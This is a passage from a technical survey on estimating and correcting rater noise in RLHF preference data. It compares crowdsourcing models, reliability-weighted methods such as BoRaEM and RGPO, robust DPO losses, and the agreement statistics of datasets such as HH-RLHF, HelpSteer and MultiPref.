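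Step 4 would not remove the limit on the log-odds if it were applied to a reward model. A known coin-flipper's label gives each answer a probability of one half. With the usual reward-model loss, such a pair pulls the prediction towards 50%, exactly as coin flips do on average. The reweighting removes the random scatter in the coin-flippers' labels but keeps their average effect, so dropping those labels would be better.

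### One label each, or several?

With a fixed budget, a researcher can label many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. Khetan and colleagues compare the two using a bound on the model's extra error. For a given total number of labels, with ℓ labels per task, the bound is proportional to

√ℓ/(1 − 2β),

where β is the average probability that step 3 gives to the wrong answer. More labels per task reduce β, but they also leave fewer tasks, which is where the √ℓ comes from. If all raters are right 90% of the time, the formula gives 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three, so one is better. If they are right 70% of the time, it gives 6.25 and 4.67, and three are better. One label is the best choice once reliability reaches 82.5%. This compares two guarantees, however, and the actual errors could compare differently.

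In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, one label per image gave the lowest error for a fixed budget, even with far worse raters. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 100 simulated raters. Only 20% of the raters were hammers, so about 28% of single labels were correct. Having ten classes probably helped, because the wrong labels were spread over nine classes, each of which got only about 8% of the labels. On yes/no tasks, the same crowd would give the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time.

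They found the same pattern on ImageNet, using 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated raters and one to nine labels per image. They also used real labels from MS-COCO, in which people had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in a photograph. When they were limited to 35,000 labels, one per photograph was again best.

Estimating the raters' reliability helped only slightly on the real data. When trained on 35,000 photographs, using all of the roughly nine labels for each, the model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with ordinary EM and 0.451 with the new method. Training on the final, corrected labels gave 0.512. The new method therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the corrected labels, and ordinary EM achieved most of that gain.

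In these experiments, the advantage of collecting only one label per item depends on the labels being linked. Ordinary EM can't estimate a rater's reliability when each image has only one label, and when Khetan and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, the results improved as they went from one label per image to five. A researcher with unlinked labels can't carry out step 2.

Single labels may still be a reasonable choice for unlinked data because of pooling. If raters are right 75% of the time, 30,000 labels can cover 30,000 pairs once, with 75% of the labels correct, or 10,000 pairs three times, with 84% of the majority votes correct. The larger set covers more pairs and contains slightly more information by the signal-to-noise measure used earlier. But it provides no agreement rate from which to estimate μ. Labelling 1,000 of the pairs twice would provide one, and if μ is 0.5, the estimate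 would usually be within about 0.06 of the true value.

### Learning scores and competence together

BoRaEM, a method that Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, published in August 2026, rates raters and learns the scores of the items they compare at the same time. It gives each item a score r and each rater a competence β between −1 and 1. The probability that the rater prefers item A to item B is

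σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse item. The method alternates between updating the raters' competences (β) and the items' scores. For example, if a rater compares many pairs that differ by 1 point and picks the higher-scoring item 60% of the time, that rater's β settles near 0.4, because σ(0.4) is about 0.6. At 50% it would settle at 0, and at 40% near −0.4.

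The method multiplies each comparison by β or β² when updating the scores, so a coin-flipper (β = 0) has no influence, whereas a label softened to 50% would pull the scores together. The limit on the log-odds also disappears if the competences are accurate.

Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 raters made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 raters made about 11,800 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method's scores put in the right order. Crowd-BT is an older method that also estimates raters' reliability.

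| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on the faces is tiny, perhaps because the people who collected the data had already removed spammers using questions with obvious answers. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial raters until they made up 44.4% of the crowd. In three tests, the added raters respectively chose at random, always chose the same side, and gave reversed answers, and a fourth test mixed all three kinds. BoRaEM and two similar methods held up best, while the plain Bradley–Terry model got much worse. The gain from estimating raters' competence therefore depends mainly on how many bad raters remain after screening. In simulations with few comparisons and no adversaries, the simpler methods did better because there was too little data to estimate each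 rater's competence.

These experiments used faces and passages, each with its own score. A reward model for a chatbot must also score replies that nobody has compared, which BoRaEM doesn't do.

BoRaEM also has the sign problem described earlier, since reversing the sign of every score and every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Some of the simulations drew β evenly from −1 to 1, so its average was about zero. About half of such crowds should produce a reversed ranking, unless something besides the labels sets the direction. Shejole and colleagues' rules fix the scores' average and scale but not their direction, which makes the high accuracy in those simulations hard to interpret.

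*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tests the sign problem directly, using a reward function that scores sequences of actions from their features. Each simulated rater labelled separate pairs, so no pair had two labels. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed the answers, but in none with one reliable rater and three who reversed them. Training in these runs started with all rewards at zero. When it started from large random rewards instead, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters, because raters who happened to agree with the random starting rewards gained trust first.

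### Dawid and Skene's method on preference pairs

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to chatbot training. Its system, RGPO, allows three answers (reply A, reply B or a tie) and estimates a table of error rates for each rater. It then labels each pair of replies in the training data with the most probable answer, discards the pairs labelled as ties, and weights the rest according to how strongly the reliable raters agree.

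The weight starts from the reliability-weighted share of votes for each reply, leaving out ties. If H is the entropy of the two shares in bits (1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote), the weight is

(tanh(1 − H) + 1)/2.

A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5. An evenly split pair therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one, although Huang and colleagues describe the weight of contentious pairs as minimal.

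They trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, and on a version of HelpSteer2 with individual labels. The baselines gave every rater the same weight. They evaluated the trained models on two standard sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, by how often their replies beat those from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also has a win rate that corrects for the advantage of longer replies.

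One experiment separated the effects of the two changes. These are the win rates for DPO, with numbers that match the main results for Llama on MultiPref:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Agreement weights only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Reliability estimates only | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Both | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

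Weighting by agreement alone did not help, and most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. The gains are modest. When Huang and colleagues varied one setting in the weight formula, the length-corrected win rate ranged from 36.07% to 39.08%, a spread larger than the improvement from RGPO itself. Every setting beat the baseline on that measure and on Arena-Hard, so the results are better evidence that RGPO helps than of how much it helps. With Qwen on MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised both AlpacaEval 2 win rates by a little over one percentage point but lowered the Arena-Hard result from 78.2% to 77.1%.

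It is also unclear whether the gain comes from knowing who is reliable. The estimation step classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer pairs. Removing the most ambiguous pairs might help even if all the raters were equally good. (It probably also explains why training took 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency.)

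They tried to rule out simple filtering as the explanation for RGPO's result by removing labels that raters had marked as uncertain. This gave a length-corrected win rate of 36.08%, well below RGPO's. But it removed only 4% of the labels, so it was a much weaker filter than RGPO. A fairer comparison would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

### Answer positions as stand-in raters

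HelpSteer2, like much public preference data, doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues assign its labels to up to six imaginary raters by each label's position in the record, so that all the labels listed first belong to one rater, all those listed second to another, and so on.

Theory predicts almost no gain from reliability weights if each position mixes labels from many random people. Take the half-hammer crowd, with μ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, and suppose each position contains equal numbers of labels from 100 random people. The variance of average reliability across positions is then only 1/100 of the variance across individuals. The formula q = μ² + 4 Var(p) gives the positions, treated as raters, a collective quality of 0.2525, barely above the minimum of 0.25. The positions are almost equally reliable, so the best weighted vote is nearly a majority vote.

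Huang and colleagues argue that the positions carry information because the estimated reliabilities range from 0.479 to 0.699, the positions differ in their scoring habits, and training improved. The first two points suggest that the positions aren't random mixtures of people, but they don't show that some positions contain better raters. One of their examples has six labels and another has five, so the later positions are empty for some pairs. If later labels were more common on contested pairs, those positions would look unreliable because their tasks were harder. If the file listed the labels in an order related to the scores, the positions could also differ even when the raters did not.

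The improvement in training doesn't show whether the rater identities are useful either. For Llama with DPO, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.78% to 31.82%, but it also increased the share of HelpSteer2 pairs discarded as ties from 12% to 32%. Dawid and Skene's method could produce this increase even if all six imaginary raters had the same error rates, because it could learn that people tend to split on true ties and classify close votes accordingly.

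The experiment that separates reliability estimates from agreement weights covers only one dataset and model, apparently MultiPref with Llama, so it doesn't show what the stand-in identities contributed. A simple test would be to shuffle the labels among the positions within each pair and rerun RGPO. If the gains remained, the positions would not have caused them.

RGPO's largest improvements on HelpSteer2 came where the baseline method had made the model worse. SimPO, a variant of DPO, lowered Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%, which is still below the rate before training.

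### Ordinary users as raters

Company records can show which ratings came from the same user even when public files don't. Cai and Li use such records to estimate how attentive ordinary chatbot users are. Nobody else labels the same pair of replies, so they apply the attentiveness model described earlier to how often each user picks the reply from the stronger of two language models. Let η be the user's attentiveness and w the share of cases in which people in general prefer the stronger model's reply. If w = 0.98, a user with η = 0.98 picks the stronger model about 49 times in 50 comparisons, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it about 30 times. If w = 0.74, the counts are about 37 and 27, and chance makes the two users harder to tell apart. If both replies come from the same model, w = 0.5 and both users are expected to pick each side 25 times.

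Cai and Li tested this in October 2025 with 400 simulated users who each compared 50 pairs. A user chose the reply that an existing reward model scored higher or, if inattentive, picked one at random. Cai and Li estimated each user's attentiveness with EM, kept the most attentive 80% of users and trained a Qwen model on those users' choices with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, so 50% would mean no improvement. For the last column, they filtered users by their true attentiveness instead of their estimated attentiveness.

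| Models that wrote the replies | w | All users | Filtered | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 7B | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Training on all the users' labels worked fairly well, as expected from the pooling argument. The filter added four to six percentage points when the models differed and nothing when they were the same. Knowing each user's true attentiveness would have added eight points in that second case, so the links were useful but this method couldn't use them. Comparing each user's choices with a trained model's predictions, as Khetan and colleagues do, might work there because it uses the content of the replies.

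The simulation favoured the filter in some ways. In one of the two simulated populations, 80% of users were attentive, the same share that the filter kept. More importantly, all the attentive users shared the preferences of a single reward model. A real user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's short answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove that person's labels.

### Losses for data without identities

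If the data have no identities at all, the researcher can change the training loss to allow for a certain rate of errors. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of being reversed. Write L for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L′ for the loss if the label were the other way round. The corrected loss is

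((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss on the correct label. The correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and the reversed label with probability ε. When we average the two cases, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the coefficients for the correct label add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which is 1 − 2ε.

Coin-flipping raters fit this assumption well, because a coin flip reverses an attentive rater's answer half the time. For any one-coin crowd, ε is (1 − μ)/2, so the denominator 1 − 2ε equals μ. With enough data, the correction therefore removes the limit on the log-odds without identifying any spammers.

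The correction increases variance. With 30% attentive raters and the rest flipping coins, ε is 0.35, and the method weights the loss for the recorded label by 2.17 and the loss for the reverse label by −1.17. The correction also weakens a safeguard in the ordinary loss, which pushes less and less on a pair as the score difference grows in the recorded direction. The corrected loss never stops pushing, so a model that can memorise single labels could drive some score differences towards infinity. Khetan and colleagues criticise a similar correction because its weights are unstable when raters are close to guessing.

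The researcher also has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise, which corresponds to a μ between 0.9 and 0.6. The researcher could estimate ε from pairs with two labels or from a few pairs with obvious answers.

A single error rate is wrong if some pairs are more confusing than others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own probability of a reversed label. This is more realistic, but single unlinked labels can't show whether people choose longer replies because they like them or because they are careless, so the answer has to come from the model's assumptions.

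Corrections for label errors can fail when the errors depend on reply length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports training a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on Anthropic's public preference data with some labels deliberately reversed. When the reversals depended on reply length and affected at least 20% of the labels, the robust method Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, GAPO, doesn't model the errors explicitly and got worse more gradually.

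Other methods train for the worst case instead of estimating an error rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) minimises the loss under the least favourable preference probabilities. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes that an attacker can reverse a limited number of labels, and it trims the training loss to reduce the damage. It proves worst-case bounds, but only for log-linear models, which are much simpler than a chatbot.

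*RE-PO* (2025) uses EM to estimate the probability that each label is correct, along with the reliability of each rater. By Bayes' rule, if a rater has reliability p and the model scores the rater's choice z points above the alternative, the odds that the label is correct are

p/(1 − p) × e^z.

If a rater is right 80% of the time, their label is 97% likely to be correct when the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the other, and only 35% likely when the model scores it 2 points below. Without rater identities, p has to be the same for everyone, so the weights given to labels differ only with the model's current scores. If early training has led the model to score longer replies higher, it will give less weight to the labels of careful raters who chose the shorter one.

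## Observation of human feedback datasets

Huang and colleagues had to invent rater identities for HelpSteer2 because the public file has none. The methods that researchers can use on existing preference data depend mostly on whether several people judged the same pair of replies and whether the file links each label to a rater.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a large dataset, and compares it with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each of the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that up to five people rated each reply in the dataset of the same name.

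| Dataset | Labels per pair | Rater identifiers | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1 | No | Median unknown |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | No | Unknown |
| MultiPref | 4 | Yes | About 184 (mean) |
| PRISM | 1 | Yes | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes | 67 (median) |

HH-RLHF permits the least analysis of rater error. It has only one label per comparison and no rater identifiers, so a developer can't use repeated labels to estimate μ or compare raters. A developer can let the reward model pool information across similar pairs, or assume an error rate as robust DPO does. Only 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons, an average of about 1,470 each, so with identifiers a researcher could have measured each person's agreement with a trained model to within about three percentage points.

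HelpSteer2 supports majority voting and an estimate of μ, but not estimates of individual reliability. PRISM links each rater's labels, but no two people judged the same pair, which rules out both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. The method of Khetan and colleagues could work because it uses a trained model as the second rater, but with only 19 comparisons per rater, chance moves a rater's agreement rate by about 11 percentage points.

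MultiPref records which labels came from the same rater and has several raters label each pair, so it can be used to run EM and belief propagation and to estimate q directly. It has four labels per pair and 184 comparisons per rater, which puts it above the threshold (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1 as long as q is above about 0.04.

In Community Alignment, most of the comparisons don't count, because only one person made them. Raters held conversations of two to four turns and wrote every prompt after the first themselves. The median rater had 26 conversations, so at most about 26 of their comparisons could involve a prompt that other people also saw. The 2,582 shared prompts guarantee only about seven shared comparisons per rater on average. With ten labels per task and r = 7, the condition is 9 × 6 × q² > 1, so q must be above about 0.14. Counting the median of 67 comparisons per rater would give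 9 × 66 × q² > 1, and q would again need only exceed 0.04. The Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours, with q at about 0.175, would pass the 0.14 threshold, but not by much. Community Alignment's raters also chose among four replies rather than two, so the yes/no formula is only a guide here.

### From agreement to accuracy

OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) reports that the 40 contractors whose preferences were used to train the model agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic's "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022), the HH-RLHF paper, reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Under the one-coin model, 73% agreement gives μ² = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46, so μ is 0.68 and mean accuracy is 84%. The same calculation for 63%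 agreement gives a mean accuracy of about 75%.

The second conversion makes a doubtful assumption, because the 63% is the agreement rate between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. If their mean advantages are μ₁ and μ₂, the agreement rate gives only the product μ₁μ₂, which is 0.26. Both groups could be right 75% of the time, or the researchers could be right 90% of the time and the crowdworkers only 66%.

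A bigger problem is that real differences of opinion can look just like errors, as in the earlier example of tasks on which opinion splits 70 to 30. Attentive raters would also agree about 63% of the time if every pair divided opinion 75 to 25.

Agreement also depends on which replies the raters see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies that expressed different values, and found that their choices varied widely within every country. Chatbots rarely offer such a range of replies. When the researchers sampled four replies to the same prompt in the usual way, the set included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. The same raters would probably agree less on the second kind of set, even though they would be just as careful and skilled.

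### Agreement after filtering

Many datasets report Cohen's kappa (κ) instead of an agreement rate. It is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When yes and no labels are equally common, κ = 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so κ = μ² under the one-coin model. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

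Published κ values vary widely. Using all the individual labels, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a weighted κ of 0.268 for preferences in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.890 for the successor to HelpSteer2.

Better raters may explain part of the difference. The new dataset drew on more than 6,400 people, and its specialist tasks required a relevant degree, software experience or fluency in the language. But much of the agreement comes from removing conflicting labels before measuring it. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart.

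If five raters each picked one of the six options at random, without reading the replies, at least three of them would land on the same side of zero. Labels on the same side are at most 2 points apart, so the filter would never drop a pair with five labels. If it kept three labels from the same side each time, the weighted κ of the surviving labels would be at least 0.86.

The real labels are certainly much better than that, since reward models trained on them did well on outside benchmarks, and pairs with only three labels did not get this benefit. But a κ measured after such filtering is very weak evidence of how reliable the raters were. The earlier datasets in the series show the same effect. In HelpSteer2, κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial ratings to 0.791 in the final data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which collected direct comparisons for the same project, reached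 a κ of 0.843 after keeping the three most similar labels and removing the most divisive pairs.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking the same person the same question twice can help to separate carelessness from taste. Suppose a rater with advantage θ = 2p − 1 labels a pair, forgets it and labels it again, with independent errors. The product of the two labels averages θ². Over the whole crowd it averages q, so the rate at which people agree with their own earlier labels is

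(1 + q)/2.

Repeated questions therefore let us measure q even when no two raters share a task, and they also test the one-coin model. If raters from one crowd agree with each other 63% of the time, μ is 0.51. If no rater is worse than chance, q can't exceed μ, so raters should repeat their own answers at most about 75% of the time. If they repeated them 90% of the time, the model would be wrong, and much of the disagreement between raters would come from stable differences between them.

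Preference datasets seldom include deliberate repeats, but some contain accidental ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for them in PRISM, where people score replies out of 100, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful a prompt is. They counted a person's scores for similar content as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

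In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In a robustness check in the same paper, 55% of about 44,000 pairs were inconsistent. The higher rate is hard to trust as a measure of self-contradiction because it barely changes with prompt similarity, from 54% for loosely similar prompts to 55% for identical ones. The larger pool may include different replies to the same prompt, which people can reasonably score differently.

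In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of these cases involved content that gave people no basis for a preference, and that in another 32%, people could reasonably have judged the reply by different standards each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive, and one rater scored it 87 and then 54. The 44 cases can't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. A person's score may also change when their preference hasn't, since a reply may score lower when it appears beside better ones.

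The evidence from PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In three of the pairs, both prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points between the two. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how much inconsistent raters affect the majority's verdict. They drew panels of five and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the detailed results show that verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together.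 Keeping only the more consistent half, as a researcher would in practice, changed about 11% of verdicts.

It's also unclear whether the new verdicts were better. For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much their scores varied overall. Someone who gives every prompt about weapons a score of 100 therefore counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about the history of weapons and 90 to a request for a bomb recipe counts as less consistent, even though the second person may have read the prompts more carefully. The consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the filter also selected stricter raters. The researchers say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

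In the data, inconsistency varied smoothly from rater to rater rather than separating good raters from bad ones, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. This looks more like a beta crowd than a spammer-hammer crowd.

They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At that rate, a typical Community Alignment rater would have supplied only three to five repeats, too few to judge an individual, which takes 15 to 20. But all 3,603 raters together would have produced more than 10,000 repeats, enough to estimate q for the crowd quite precisely.

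### How noisy is HH-RLHF?

HH-RLHF has no repeated or overlapping labels, so researchers need a new judge to measure its error rate. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 of its pairs. Unlike the original raters, these three could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad.

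In 25% of pairs, their majority preferred the reply that the original rater had rejected, and in another 25% it called both replies bad. When the majority preferred one reply, it therefore matched the original label at most two thirds of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic reported. The sample is small, so the true share of reversed pairs could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%. The three also agreed only moderately with one another (κ = 0.46), so their majority is weak evidence of the correct label.

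Yeh and colleagues sorted the causes of unreliable labels into six groups:

| Cause | Pairs on which the three disagreed | Pairs they called "both bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Both replies harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both replies false or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

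The 2% figure for mistakes covers only pairs on which the three new raters disagreed with one another. The table leaves out the pairs whose label all three reversed, where most of the original rater's clear mistakes would appear. In one reversed pair, the user had asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater chose the reply about board games over one that suggested dancing and hiking.

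In the "both bad" pairs, the fault is in the question, not the rater. In one, a user asks for advice on robbing a neighbour, and both replies give it. A careful rater who must pick one may as well choose at random. If raters do so on a quarter of pairs, an overall agreement rate of 63% implies about 67% agreement on the rest. If all raters are equally accurate, their mean accuracy on those remaining pairs would be about 79%.

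*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a much larger estimate, reporting that 39% of HH-RLHF is potentially noisy. It used Cleanlab, which generally trains a classifier and flags the labels that the classifier confidently contradicts. "Noisy" therefore means that a model disagreed with the label, and no person checked the 125,334 flagged items.

Those items also appear to be single replies rather than pairs. The paper counts 321,600 of them and trains its reward models to score one reply at a time, which means treating the chosen reply in each pair as good and the rejected one as bad. This mislabels one reply whenever both are good or both are bad, even if the comparison was right.

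The same tool flagged 4% of labels in HelpSteer and 6% in UltraFeedback, where raters scored each reply separately. It flagged 48% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons. This suggests that much of the estimated noise comes from turning comparisons into absolute labels.

The two HH-RLHF studies may be compatible. If Yeh and colleagues are right about the data, an ideal judge of single replies would dispute both labels in the 25% of pairs that are reversed, and one of the two labels in the 25% that are "both bad". That is 37.5% of all labels, close to Cleanlab's 39%. The match could be a coincidence, since Cleanlab's classifier is far from ideal, but the calculation shows that an estimate of 39% for single replies can be consistent with a much lower rate of mistaken comparisons.

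### When a rater's judgment shifts

The one-coin model assumes that each rater has a fixed probability of labeling an item correctly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could change this probability. The hypothesis is that people who have worked for long periods under strain, or with distressing material, start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

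A simple model illustrates the effect. If a share f of labels comes from raters in a state that raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the average probability rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. More labels would not remove this shift, because it isn't random error. A reward model that fitted the labels exactly would score the comforting reply 0.12 points higher. If the penalty for diverging from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, ideal training then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by about 3.3.

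Raters who work for the same company on the same material may also shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Standard quality checks would miss the problem, because raters who shift together still agree with one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data on preference raters, and their numbers are only illustrative. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see much worse material. The idea can still be tested. If it is right, raters' preferences should drift within a working session, and drift more after distressing prompts, even when the mix of topics stays the same. Testing this requires rater identifiers, timestamps and the order of tasks, and few public datasets have all three. Repeating a few pairs at the start and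 end of each session would be a more direct check.

### Error to remove or difference to keep

HelpSteer3's filter discards pairs on which raters strongly disagree. Wang and colleagues argue that such disagreement means either that the task was too subjective or that some raters missed something important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters' preferences diverged on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, excluding cases where all raters were nearly indifferent. In a sample of these pairs, the researchers found that errors in the replies contributed to 24% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref, while differences in length contributed to 44% and 38%, respectively.

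The researchers looked at pairs that people had disagreed about and identified plausible reasons, but this doesn't show that the disagreement reflects taste. Two people flipping coins could also split on the necklace question, and anyone who read the replies afterwards would notice that one was much longer. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. To show that the disagreement reflects taste, they would need to know whether a person who chose the long reply would choose it again, or usually prefers long replies. Labels linked by rater could show whether someone usually prefers long replies.

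Their experiments with reward models are more persuasive about what merging the labels does. A model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the preferred reply an average probability of 79% on pairs where raters agreed. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, it still gave one reply 66%. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, but the model was still about as confident on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Their alternative, a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, was considerably better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

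Keeping raters' disagreement in the data doesn't settle what a chatbot should do with it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling everyone's feedback anonymously avoids this question. One goal they consider is maximising total benefit, which can conflict with the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the short necklace reply, while 40% strongly prefer the long one and each benefit three times as much from getting their preference. The long reply does more good in total, although the consensus label favours the short one. Estimating raters' reliability can't settle whether to follow the majority or maximise total benefit.

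### What spam filters remove

Everyone in this dispute wants to remove raters who don't read the replies, but many filters flag raters who disagree with others. For example, HelpSteer2's quality checks removed labels from raters whose agreement with other raters was consistently low.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such filters work when opinions differ. It used two datasets whose creators had identified spammers by other means, including attention checks. "Spammer" here means any rater who failed the quality checks, not only those who answered at random. In one dataset, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the safety of 350 items. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three common measures of reliability and removed those at the bottom.

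On the survey, none of the filters classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the safety data, two of the three helped slightly, and they worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% excluded many honest dissenters and moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters.

The filters failed because they were designed to catch erratic spammers. Most of the real spammers gave labels that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Suppose that on each task, 80% of careful raters would answer "no". Two careful raters would agree 68% of the time, but a spammer who always answers "no" would agree with a careful rater 80% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would rank the spammer above the careful raters.

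Shuffling the order of the replies in preference data exposes a rater who always picks the first reply, but not a rater who always picks the longer one.

The obvious reply to Fleisig and colleagues is that leaving the spam in also distorts the data. If 60% of genuine raters would answer "yes" and 15% of the crowd are spammers who always answer "no", the share of "yes" falls to 51%. If spammers make up 19% of the crowd, as in the survey, the share of "yes" falls below half and the majority verdict is wrong. On questions where most genuine raters already agree with the spammers, the repeated answers also make opinion look more uniform than it is.

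Fleisig and colleagues suggest filtering out spam using evidence other than disagreement, such as unambiguous test questions or the time spent on each task. Repeated pairs would also help, although a rater who always picks the longer reply would pass that test. How far the results apply to preference pairs is unknown. Of the 22 datasets the researchers considered, only these two were available and included both several labels per question and the labels of known spammers.
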